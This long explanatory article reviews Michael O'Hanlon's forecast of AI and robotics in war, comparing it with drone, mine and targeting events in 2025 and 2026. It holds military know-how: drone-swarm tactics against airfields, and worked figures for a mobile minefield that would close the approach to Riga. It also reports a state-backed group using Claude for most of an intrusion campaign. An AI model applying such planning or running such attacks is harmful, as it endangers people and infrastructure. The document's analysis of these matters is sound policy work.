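# Michael O'Hanlon's "The role of AI in future warfare"

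## What is the essay, and how does O'Hanlon forecast military technology?

*The role of AI in future warfare* is a short essay by the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon on how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) may change war by 2040. The Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published it in "A Blueprint for the Future of AI", a series on the problems raised by AI and other new technologies and possible policy responses. O'Hanlon is director of research in foreign policy at Brookings. He studied physics and engineering at Princeton before taking a doctorate there in public and international affairs, and began his career as a defence budget analyst. He concludes that robotics and AI could be central to warfare by 2040 even if nobody builds a "terminator", the walking killer robot seen in films.

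O'Hanlon very probably wrote the essay in the second half of 2018, though it is sometimes dated 2019. He says his scenario comes from "a future book I am writing", *The Senkaku Paradox*, which came out in 2019. The latest source in the Brookings footnotes is a magazine issue dated July/August 2018. The book's subtitle was also not yet final, since the essay has "Limited Stakes" where O'Hanlon elsewhere has "Small Stakes".

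Most of the essay follows an imagined Russian attack on a Baltic state and the trouble NATO would have in reversing it. O'Hanlon focuses there on swarms, which are groups of many robotic devices that coordinate their movements and attacks, and on unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs), which are submersible robots that can carry sensors or explosives. He mentions AI by name only a handful of times, and the one technical use he gives for it is making a network of such devices "largely autonomous". He spends one sentence on whether arms control could stop autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. He doubts it could, partly because he expects the United States to want some of its own.

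O'Hanlon's longer Brookings report, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (September 2018), draws on the same book manuscript as the essay and includes material the essay leaves out. In the report, he explains his forecasting method and argues that the speed of combat will tempt armed forces to let machines decide when to fire. He also discusses AI as an aid to intelligence analysis, using the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery. An abridged version with the same title was published in 2020 for readers of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, and much of the text on computers and robots reappeared in a policy brief, *Military Innovation and Technological Change* (2022).

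### The argument that produced the method

O'Hanlon's way of forecasting came out of a debate in the 1990s. After American precision weapons performed extremely well in the Gulf War of 1991, much of the strategic community in Washington believed that a revolution in military affairs (RMA) had begun, meaning a change in technology, organisation and tactics large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete. Their model was the 1930s and 1940s, the years of the blitzkrieg, the aircraft carrier and the atomic bomb. In the ChinaTalk interview *War in Taiwan*, O'Hanlon recalls people wondering whether war would turn "standoffish, antiseptic, autonomous, robotic".

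Some advocates of a revolution in military affairs wanted the United States to cut its combat forces and overseas presence to pay for research and prototypes. They relied on Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. According to O'Hanlon's *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, published alongside the companion report, they tended to assume that rockets, bioengineering and ground vehicles were beginning to improve at a similar rate.

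O'Hanlon thought one could check predictions about military technology against trends in the underlying technologies. For instance, some enthusiasts expected light vehicles travelling at up to 200 km/h to replace the Abrams tank, relying on sensors and speed rather than armour to survive. He looked at the trends in engines and armour and found little that would make such vehicles possible.

### How he makes a forecast

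O'Hanlon extended that check to the whole field in his 2000 book, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*. He split military technology into 29 categories and sorted them into four groups. One group covers sensors, and another covers computers and communications. A third covers missiles, vehicles, ships and aircraft, along with their engines, fuels and armour. The last is a mix of other technologies, from lasers to biological weapons. He then forecast how far each category would advance in twenty years.

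O'Hanlon starts with physics because it can rule out some technologies. He points out that light and radio waves of any wavelength tend not to travel more than 100 to 200 metres through water. Sonar is also a mature technology, so submarines were going to stay hard to find, despite talk in the 1990s of new sensors that would make the oceans "transparent".

The Earth's curvature, for example, limits how far radar can see, and better electronics will not change that. Because the Earth is about 8,000 miles across, Pythagoras' theorem puts the distance to the horizon at roughly 90 times the square root of the radar's altitude, with both measured in miles. O'Hanlon calculates that an aircraft nine miles up can see a ship 270 miles away, and a satellite at 400 miles can see out to 1,800 miles. The atmosphere bends radar slightly, which may add up to 30 percent to the range at some wavelengths.

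After considering the physics, O'Hanlon reads the scientific, engineering and defence literature to see how fast the people working on each technology expect it to progress. For engines, the companion report relies on a 2014 paper by a well-known specialist, who projected gains of 2 to 5 percent in each of about a dozen aspects of how an engine works. Together, these gains are useful but will not change how armies fight.

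Last, he asks experts, including people at several of the American weapons laboratories, for their reactions to his draft estimates. An outsider cannot easily repeat this step. O'Hanlon says in Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021) that anyone can do the physics and the reading, but that his access to the laboratories came from years in the field and from the connections that Brookings provides.

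The twenty-year horizon is also part of the method, because many weapons take about two decades to develop. Most of what an army will field in twenty years is therefore already being researched or designed. The F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine, both prominent in the American inventory by 2020, were already in research or development in 2000. O'Hanlon admits that it is "almost too grandiose" to speak of predicting big platforms like these.

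Each category then gets one of three grades:

- *Moderate* means that performance (speed, range, lethality and so on) improves by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent, over the twenty years.
- *High* means that the technology does its battlefield tasks far better than before, by perhaps 50 to 100 percent where one can put a number on it.
- *Revolutionary* means that it can do important tasks that nobody can now even attempt.

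O'Hanlon calls these terms "subjective and somewhat imprecise". In 2000 he gave the top grade to just two categories, computer hardware and computer software.

For 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon kept the framework and added ten categories. Four concern computing: AI together with big data, offensive cyber operations, quantum computing, and the networking of many systems into one. The other six are satellites, battery-powered engines, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing and human enhancement. He writes that he retained all 29 old categories, which would make 39, but his table has 38 rows because long-range kinetic energy weapons are missing, which he doesn't mention.

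O'Hanlon's account of AI in the companion report fits the image-recognition systems of its day. He describes computers that learn by trial and error, with some signal of when they are right, and then apply what they learned to new data, such as photographs that may contain missiles. He considers the odds of major breakthroughs by 2040 high. The Pentagon's annual spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work rose from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017. O'Hanlon concludes that he expects computers and robotics to keep changing quickly and AI to join them, while most sensors and most large vehicles change slowly. He made the same distinction between digital and other technologies in the 2022 brief.

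### The record from 2000 to 2020

O'Hanlon publicly graded his own forecasts, which few forecasters do. Shortly before the forecast period ended, he reviewed all 29 of his predictions from 2000 and, "at the risk of provoking hecklers", gave himself an A-minus.

O'Hanlon acknowledges two mistakes in his earlier forecast. He had rated robotics "high" when it should have been "revolutionary"; by 2018 the Defense Department had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles. He had also predicted the rise in computing power, but not how vulnerable it would make the armed forces that came to depend on it. He writes that this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the twenty years, though nobody can be sure how severe it is because no war between evenly matched powers tested it in that time.

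His revised grades, counted row by row, are less flattering than the A-minus.

| Grade in 2000 | Categories | Unchanged in 2018 | Changed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | Seven down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Missiles, and radar and radio sensors, up to high |

Nineteen of the 29 grades stayed the same after revision, but none of the eight "high" grades did. A forecast of "moderate" in every row would have matched 24 of the revised grades, and one that made an exception only for computers would have matched 26.

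The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody in 2000 could know that "moderate" was the safe answer, and the RMA camp believed nearly the opposite. O'Hanlon's main claim against them was that no general revolution was coming, and his misses mostly strengthen it, since he had expected too much progress in seven of the ten. But a planner dividing a budget would most want help with the middle of the scale, the technologies that are promising but uncertain, and the method didn't help with those.

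O'Hanlon also applies his grades more loosely than the percentages suggest. He reports that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times more sensitive in twenty years, measured by pixels per array, and that a modern fighter engine may have twice the thrust of one from a generation earlier. He graded both categories moderate, although both gains are too large for that grade by his own numbers. He grants that the infrared grade is debatable.

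O'Hanlon's upgrade of robotics from "high" to "revolutionary" looks generous by his own second definition of revolutionary change. In the companion report, he defines it as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete while making new ones possible. But he writes in the retrospective that drones and other robots had an impact in niches and had generally not displaced older systems, so the original "high" looks about right. O'Hanlon did all the ratings himself, and someone else with the same evidence might have rated a fair number of the technologies differently.

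The method's main strength is that the forecaster has to consider the dull categories along with the exciting ones. O'Hanlon himself argues that going through the list one item at a time discourages the hyperbole that comes from picking out whichever technologies look most promising.

The physics is also a safeguard. In Defense News, O'Hanlon gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo war, when some people expected NATO's air power to cow the Serbian militias easily. The aircraft had to stay above 15,000 feet to reduce the danger from air defences, and the Balkans are cloudy in early spring. People could have worked out without secret intelligence that pilots at that height would struggle to find small groups of men on the ground.

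O'Hanlon acknowledges that his method is weaker at predicting how technologies will combine and how organisations will use them. He missed the scale of the change in robotics because he had examined technologies one by one, whereas the rapid progress in drones came from combining cheap computing, miniaturisation and other advances. The attacks of September 2001 and the wars that followed also gave the American military urgent reasons to experiment. Yet he says the same military built vulnerable computers into almost everything it owned, with little thought for what an enemy might do to them. He could not have predicted either the inventiveness or the carelessness from engineering trends alone. Adding more categories of technology to the method would not solve this problem. He concludes in the retrospective that forecasting a single technology is feasible, but that forecasting how armed forces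 will combine several into a new way of fighting is much harder.

A swarm is a combination of this kind. It needs batteries, sensors, communications and software to mature at about the same time, and a navy or army willing to buy the devices in quantity and learn to fight with them. O'Hanlon is confident that the parts will exist by 2040, and his method is more reliable for that kind of forecast. He also pictures someone assembling the parts and using them well, but he trusts his method less for predicting that. The last time he forecast robotics, by his own account, he guessed too low.

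## How could swarms and smart mines keep NATO out of the Baltic?

O'Hanlon imagines a war that begins sometime before 2040, when Russian troops without insignia, like the "green men" who appeared in Crimea in 2014, seize a small farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia. They say they have come to defend its Russian speakers. Moscow's real aim is to make the members of NATO, who have all promised to defend both countries, quarrel over whether the village is worth a war.

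Taking it back could require a deployment on the scale of Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991. O'Hanlon writes that even with present technology, Russia might disrupt that deployment with cyberattacks, missile strikes on ports and large ships, a high-altitude nuclear burst to disable electronics, or a few nuclear strikes on chosen targets. If NATO arrived safely and started winning, Russia would have to choose between escalating and losing.

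O'Hanlon expects some of this to improve for NATO by 2040. Its commitment to the Baltic states may be firmer (Finland and Sweden have joined the alliance since he wrote), and its weapons should be harder to hack. Lasers may protect a port or an airfield, but doubling the distance to a target cuts the energy that reaches it to a quarter, so they are unlikely to cover a whole network of railways, bridges and depots. Cheap robots could also greatly increase the number of things NATO has to find and destroy.

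### Quadcopters at airfields

Swarms of quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, might attack NATO's air bases. Each would carry several kilograms of explosive, enough to destroy a modern jet if it went off in the right place. If lasers guarded a base, the swarm could attack from another direction or with more drones than the lasers could handle. It could also stay out of range and wait for aircraft to take off or land.

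Ukraine did something close to this in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries. It had the lorries driven close to several air bases, then opened the cabin roofs by remote control to release the drones. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed. Even the American estimate amounts to about one aircraft hit for every six drones.

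The operation supports O'Hanlon's claim about what a few kilograms of explosive can do to a parked aircraft. AI played a smaller part. Ukrainian pilots each controlled one drone through Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, drones that lost their signal switched to AI software that kept them on a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically at the target. People had chosen the targets, and the drones did not coordinate with one another, so they were remotely piloted weapons with an autonomous backup rather than a swarm.

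Spiderweb also took about eighteen months to prepare and relied on surprise. The Russian bombers stood in the open, and hardened shelters would have protected many of them. O'Hanlon doesn't discuss shelters, although they are one of the simpler defenses against small drones.

### Robots against convoys

For attacks on roads, O'Hanlon draws on a 1998 study by RAND, an American research organisation, of a hypothetical Iraqi armoured advance into Saudi Arabia. RAND estimated that some 10,000 weapons, each with 40 Skeet submunitions, would destroy several thousand vehicles and stop the advance, at a cost of several billion dollars. A Skeet is a small charge that scans the ground as it falls and fires a slug of metal when its sensors detect a vehicle. Nobody approves the individual shots, so it is already an autonomous weapon, though a simple one that needs no AI.

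RAND's estimate comes to 400,000 Skeets, or 100 per vehicle if "several thousand" vehicles means 4,000. O'Hanlon suggests that small robots could deliver such munitions against trains or NATO convoys on their way to Poland and the Baltic states, perhaps after special forces had hidden the robots on NATO territory. He doesn't recalculate how many munitions this would take. The existing American bomb carries 40 Skeets and is in the 1,000-pound class, so 400,000 Skeets would require 10,000 bombs weighing about 4,500 tonnes. That is far too much for a hidden fleet of small robots, so the idea needs munitions that hit much more often.

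Piloted drones now provide that accuracy, since an operator watching through a camera can steer one into a single vehicle. More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog 2025, a May exercise in Estonia that tested this very close to O'Hanlon's imagined village. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. The NATO troops had reportedly made little effort to hide their tents and vehicles.

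Nobody fired real weapons in the Hedgehog exercise, and a convoy with jammers, guns and some practice at hiding would presumably do better. The exercise is good evidence that NATO units were unprepared for drones in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people flew the drones and picked the targets.

### Mines that move

The most original threat O'Hanlon describes is a smart mine that can move, in effect an armed unmanned underwater vehicle. Smart mines can tell one type of ship from another before they detonate. In a crisis, NATO now worries about a couple of dozen Russian submarines. With these mobile mines in the Baltic, it might have to search for hundreds or even thousands of dangerous objects. Mines have caused most of the US Navy's ship losses since the Second World War, and O'Hanlon notes that the Navy has mainly dealt with them by staying away.

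When a navy clears a lane through an ordinary minefield, the lane stays clear until the enemy lays more mines. O'Hanlon describes a "self-healing" minefield, in which the surviving devices exchange information and move to close the gap. NATO could try to jam their communications, but he says Russia could put out more devices than it needs and program each to change position every so often, steering by inertial guidance or by following the seabed. Some gaps would then close by chance, without a central computer having to locate them.

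Devices that cannot communicate cannot coordinate, so under this fallback they would no longer be a swarm. Each would be a fully autonomous weapon, because it would have to identify and attack a ship with no possibility of a person stepping in. Even without jamming, remote control would be difficult, because radio hardly travels through water. A pilot could steer a submerged device only through a cable, an aerial at the surface or a slow acoustic link. The case for autonomy is therefore much stronger for mobile mines than for quadcopters.

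When O'Hanlon wrote, such networks were mostly an idea. He cites a 2013 RAND study that put them between 1 and 3 on a nine-step technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. He thought the components were much closer to ready. Automated sensors were largely available, and about ten years earlier drug traffickers could build semi-submersible boats with a ten-ton payload for less than $1 million each.

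### The Riga calculation

To show that Russia could afford this, O'Hanlon estimates how many armed UUVs it would take to close the approach to Riga, the Latvian capital. He starts with a picket line, a row of armed devices spaced so that any ship crossing it passes within range of at least one. The approach is about 40 miles wide near the port. He puts the line three to five miles offshore, where the water is at least 100 feet deep and hides submerged objects.

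O'Hanlon bases the reach of each device on the American Mark 48 torpedo, which can typically lock on to a target 4,000 yards (about 2.3 miles) away. Each device therefore covers about 4.5 miles of the line. He says the devices might be spaced one to five miles apart, though at five miles a ship could slip through a gap of nearly half a mile. He chooses one mile to allow several shots at each ship, which requires 40 devices.

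At that spacing, a ship passes within range of five devices if it sails directly over one, and within range of four if it sails midway between two. Three lines need 120 devices. O'Hanlon suggests multiplying by two, three or four to allow for malfunctions and NATO's clearing efforts. That gives 240 to 480 devices, while his own total is 200 to 500.

The numbers also support his claim that the minefield could "play the odds" without communications. If 40 devices are at random points along the line, the chance that none is within reach of a particular ship is (1 − 4.5/40)⁴⁰, or about 1 percent. If NATO removes half of them, the chance rises to about 9 percent. With three lines, each reduced by half, a ship has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through without coming within reach of a device. A ship within reach might still not be hit, because the devices would have to distinguish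 NATO transports from ferries and merchant ships, and the transports could use decoys.

O'Hanlon imagines Russia releasing the devices from Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. The journey is roughly 500 km by sea and would take three or four days at three or four knots, a common speed for small UUVs. He thinks existing batteries could power the trip.

His weakest number is the price. He expects the whole network to cost no more than several hundred million dollars, which implies about $1 million per device. Recent prices, all approximate, suggest a wider range:

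| Device | Price each | 200 devices | 500 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon's implied figure | $1 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Marichka, a Ukrainian one-way attack UUV | $0.43 million | $86 million | $215 million |
| Lionfish, a small US Navy UUV, unarmed | $1.7 million | $340 million | $850 million |
| Mark 48 torpedo, with nothing to carry it | $4–5 million | $0.8–1 billion | $2–2.5 billion |

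The Marichka seems cheap, but it is slow and has to reach the ship, so it could not chase a transport across two miles of water. If its useful reach were a tenth of the torpedo's, Russia would need ten times as many for the same coverage, or 2,400 to 4,800 devices costing $1 billion to $2 billion. The Lionfish is much too small to carry a heavy torpedo. A network with the reach O'Hanlon assumes would therefore probably cost billions at these prices, though Russian labour and parts may be cheaper. Russia spends well over $100 billion a year on its armed forces, so it could still afford to close the port of Riga, but closing every useful port in the Baltic states would be a more serious expense.

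### What naval drones have done so far

Ukraine has shown that a country with hardly any navy can hurt a fleet with uncrewed boats. Its Magura V5 carries 500 to 700 pounds of explosive and is small enough to avoid radar and enter a harbour. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits such boats with decimating Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In May 2025, Magura-7 boats carrying infrared-guided missiles also shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters. Operators steer both models remotely.

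Underwater attacks have been rarer. In December 2025 the SBU said its Sub Sea Baby underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine at the port of Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage. Even if the SBU is right, a submarine at its berth is an easier target than a transport at sea, because the attacker knows where it is in advance and the drone mainly has to navigate there. O'Hanlon's devices would have to wait for days or weeks, recognise the right ship and catch it as it passed.

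### The mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The mine-clearing part of the forecast faced its hardest test in 2026 in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. O'Hanlon had used the Persian Gulf as his benchmark. He cites Caitlin Talmadge's estimate in *Closing Time* (2008) that the US Navy and its allies would need a month or more to clear Iranian mines. He also notes that a critic, William O'Neil, argued that simple mines might take less than a month. O'Hanlon expected mobile mines to be much harder to clear.

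The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. By mid-March tanker traffic had plummeted because Iran threatened to attack ships (Talmadge 2026, *The Hormuz minefield*). Iran also laid mines, but only about a dozen in March, according to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships*. The Pentagon said that Iran laid more on 23 April. By June the estimate was about 80. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) says the main types are the Maham 3 and Maham 7, which are hard to find because they deflect sonar.

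The mines detected in the Strait of Hormuz are far simpler than the ones O'Hanlon imagines. The Maritime Executive's *Floating and Bottom Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* describes the Maham 3 as a moored mine whose acoustic sensors can detect a ship from about ten feet away, whereas O'Hanlon's devices would have a reach of 12,000 feet. The Maham 7 lies on the bottom, and neither mine moves to fill a gap.

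Clearing the mines still took months. CENTCOM (2026), the American military command for the Middle East, announced the start of the work on 11 April. The Navy had cleared a narrow channel farther from the Iranian coast by early May, but Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, did not declare the main shipping lanes clear until 27 August, 138 days after the work began. Even then, maritime authorities were still warning of drifting or uncharted mines, Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*. Allied officials privately doubted that the Americans had found all of the 80 to 150 mines they believed Iran had laid, according to Harney (2026), in *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free*. American officials rejected that assessment.

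Talmadge's estimate therefore holds up well, especially the words "or more". O'Neil's objection might have held up too if there had been no fighting. In RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the mine-warfare specialist Scott Savitz, who led the 2013 study that O'Hanlon cites, said clearance might take days in quiet conditions but months under fire. Mine-hunting vessels move slowly along predictable paths and can barely defend themselves. The US Navy was also short of them. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* relays reports that three American ships normally assigned to this work in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June.

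Robots did much of the searching. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that the Navy's underwater drones scanned the main lane and found more than 100 objects that might be mines. Small teams of divers worked alongside unmanned boats and submersibles, often at night, and a diver might still have had to swim up to a mine and place a charge on it. Accounts differ on who cleared the mines. Cooper credited divers, SEALs and aircraft, while Axios reported that private companies under contract removed or detonated them.

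Iran has also tried to re-mine the lanes. In August, American forces hit two launchers on Larak Island loaded with rockets carrying sea mines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*. In late November they destroyed an unmanned boat before it could lay mines, and on 3 December another. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, adds that Iran's recent claims of tankers striking mines remain unsubstantiated. These boats' mines don't move once laid, and the boats may well be remotely operated. But a supply of crewless minelayers would give Iran a crude substitute for O'Hanlon's self-healing minefield, since it could reopen gaps in the defence of the strait without risking sailors.

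Hormuz suggests that O'Hanlon overestimated the technology Russia would need to delay NATO by weeks. Instead of mobile, communicating mines, perhaps a hundred ordinary ones might be enough, with missiles and drones to harass the clearing force. The comparison is limited because a military convoy would accept risks that shipowners and their insurers can refuse, and because NATO would have more mine-hunting ships nearby in the Baltic than the United States had in the Gulf.

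### NATO's options

O'Hanlon thinks NATO could try to destroy the UUVs before Russia releases them. The United States tried this with Iran's mines. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), Cooper told lawmakers in May that more than 700 airstrikes had destroyed over 90 percent of an inventory of about 8,000. That could still leave as many as 800, several times the number Iran is thought to have laid. In the Baltic, the same approach would escalate a crisis that began over a village, because NATO would have to bomb Kaliningrad, which is Russian territory.

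NATO could also send its own swarms to find and neutralise the attacking devices. The searches in Hormuz show that underwater robots can help, but the mines there did not move. If mines move, a sonar map starts to go out of date as soon as the search vehicle passes.

Jamming is more promising against aerial drones than against mines that can work alone. Participants in a workshop described by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considered an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region and preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare. They regarded a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as highly escalatory. The accompanying report found that military AI does not in itself make the use of such nuclear weapons more likely, although it can worsen existing risks of accidents and unintended escalation.

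NATO could also avoid the Baltic Sea altogether. American, Canadian and British forces could land in France, the Netherlands or Germany and travel east, collecting allied help on the way. O'Hanlon thinks this might eventually work, but it would be slow, and the roads and railways would be exposed to attack. Russia might also doubt that NATO had the will to do it, and then deterrence could fail even though NATO was capable of winning.

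O'Hanlon still expects NATO to be favoured in a purely conventional war in eastern Europe, because it has far more resources than Russia and plenty of territory behind the front. The United States and its Pacific allies would probably have neither advantage against China. A few hundred UUVs off Riga could delay NATO's ships for weeks while its governments argued about the village, though they would not defeat the alliance.

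## Will machines be allowed to decide when to fire?

A jammed sea mine would have to choose its own targets, and O'Hanlon expects other weapons to get the same freedom. In the companion report, O'Hanlon predicts that armed forces will probably let some robots decide when to use force. He is forecasting this rather than recommending it, and he gives most of his reasons in that report:

- Military operations will have to happen very fast. In many cases, this will give armed forces a reason to do without a person in the decision-making loop, meaning someone who must approve each use of force before it happens.
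- Russia and China are making progress in AI, and one or both may soon set the pace in robots that fight.
- Limits on automated force would be hard to negotiate, even if they are desirable, because Russia and quite possibly other countries would oppose them.

In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon expects the United States to want some autonomous weapons of its own and says a ban would be hard to verify.

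Jamming seems to be another reason to let machines decide when to fire, but O'Hanlon never quite says so. The companion report warns that jamming could cut units off from their headquarters, and mentions that the US Army was studying how a brigade might fight alone for a long time. Human soldiers in that position can make their own decisions. Jamming becomes an argument for autonomy only when it cuts off a robot from its operator, because the robot must then either hold its fire or decide for itself.

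O'Hanlon cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) only for the claim about American incentives. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. His book also considers limits narrower than a full ban, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

O'Hanlon calls the subject "highly fraught" and says that the risks are serious and require careful ethical and legal oversight. But he doesn't say who would provide that oversight, which weapons should be off limits or who would answer for a mistake. He comes closest to setting a limit when he says that the United States might avoid lethal, offensive swarms and still use defensive ones, for instance to shield Seoul from North Korean artillery.

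### The argument from speed

O'Hanlon's main example is a swarm whose members share information about the enemy and concentrate their attacks where the defences are weakest. He calls this kind of combat "hyperwar", a word he takes from John Allen, a retired Marine general and later president of Brookings, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur. Their 2017 article, *On Hyperwar*, defines it as conflict in which people have almost no part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. O'Hanlon mentions only its speed and intensity. More modestly, he expects machines to fire without approval in some cases while people direct the rest of the war.

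In missile defence, the argument is clearly right. By O'Hanlon's formula for the radar horizon, a ship's radar 80 feet above the water can first detect a missile skimming the waves when it is about 11 miles away. A missile flying at 600 mph arrives 66 seconds later, and one flying at 1,800 mph arrives in 22. Navies have long let machines fire on their own in such cases. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot.

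Airfields could face the same problem with drones. If guards first notice twenty quadcopters a mile away, flying at 60 mph, they have one minute, or three seconds per drone.

An attacker is usually in less of a hurry, because the attacker chooses the moment. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) reports that clearance for American pilots to strike could take five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The longer waits came with more restrictive rules, which commanders could relax without handing the decision to a machine.

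Speed is a good reason to automate some defences, but a weaker reason to automate attacks on people or buildings. This difference could shrink if both sides used swarms, because an attacking swarm that had to wait for human permission to fire would lose to automated defences.

Keeping a person in the loop is also less of a safeguard when that person has little time to think. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to question this before firing.

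### Finding targets in Iran

O'Hanlon also expected AI to change intelligence work. He thought computers would automatically combine data from many satellites and other sensors, making armed forces less dependent on a few large satellites that an enemy could shoot down. He cites the company Planet, whose nearly 200 small satellites photographed the Earth's whole surface every day at a resolution of about three metres. Software could compare the pictures from day to day, but a 12-metre missile launcher would be only about four pixels long, so the software might notice a change without being able to tell what caused it.

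Recognising the object is a separate task, and O'Hanlon introduces Project Maven to discuss it. By the 2026 war with Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System included Anthropic's language model Claude and was helping to plan the bombing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the American command used the two together to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

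Steckler relays figures from an official at the American agency that analyses satellite imagery. The military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At its reported peak, the system could process around 15 times that many targets a day, so finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign.

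O'Hanlon foresaw the image recognition but did not discuss software that ranks targets, which is much closer to the decision to fire. Maven still leaves that decision to people, but at 5,000 targets a day, a single officer working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each. With fifty officers on duty at all times, each target could get about 14 minutes. The value of human approval depends a great deal on staffing and on whether the officers can examine the evidence themselves or see only the software's summary.

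Kane and Chaudhry also warn that a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. They cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The test dates from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But people could defer even more to a confident machine as it becomes more reliable, because they will see it make fewer mistakes.

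An airstrike in the war killed more than 175 children and teachers at a school in Minab. Steckler says the strike is under formal investigation. He does not say that AI picked the school, and it would be wrong to assume so. But human review is supposed to prevent this kind of error, whether a person or a machine first proposes the target.

### Cyberattacks that adapt

O'Hanlon forecasts a more efficient kind of "advanced persistent threat", the usual term for skilled intruders who break into a network and stay there. He imagines automated attacks, backed by massive computing power, that would keep adjusting their tactics to the defences they met.

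Something like this happened within about seven years. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including looking for weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in a campaign.

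The attackers didn't have to assemble the enormous computing power O'Hanlon expected, because they could use a commercial product. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming it had found login details that did not work. This was espionage, and disabling NATO's weapons or railways during a war would be a different task, against defenders who were on alert. Still, people gave a machine a hostile objective and let it choose most of the steps, and they didn't need to wait for new laws or treaties to do it.

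### Selva's robot, ten years on

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, said that in about a decade the United States might be able to build a robot that could decide when to shoot and whom to kill, but that it had no plans to do so. O'Hanlon quotes this forecast and argues that robots will probably get some authority to use force even if nobody builds the kind Selva described.

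The decade is now over, and Steckler writes that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot and that most drones there are only as good as their pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Some drones can recognise targets, or continue towards one the pilot has already selected if the signal fails. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells AI guidance modules for $300. Steckler also cites a March 2025 CSIS report, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although their precision remained low.

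Jamming has encouraged this work, but it has also encouraged a much simpler solution. A growing number of drones in Ukraine are connected to their pilots by a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. This keeps a person in control as far as the cable reaches, so an army that loses its radio link doesn't necessarily have to let the drone decide when to fire.

Whether Selva was right depends on how well the robot has to choose its targets. A machine that recognises a human shape and attacks it could readily be built, but a cheap drone that can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or a working tank from a wrecked one, is not yet feasible. The best object-recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, because a small drone can carry only limited computing and battery power. Steckler thinks large, expensive aircraft will overcome this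 problem much sooner.

People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed this problem. For this section, a drone is autonomous if it flies to an area and attacks the first tank it recognises, but not if it finishes an attack on a target its pilot selected. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports campaigners' claims that armed forces have already tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza, while NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes humans as remaining in control for now, if very remotely. Some of this disagreement is probably about definitions rather than events.

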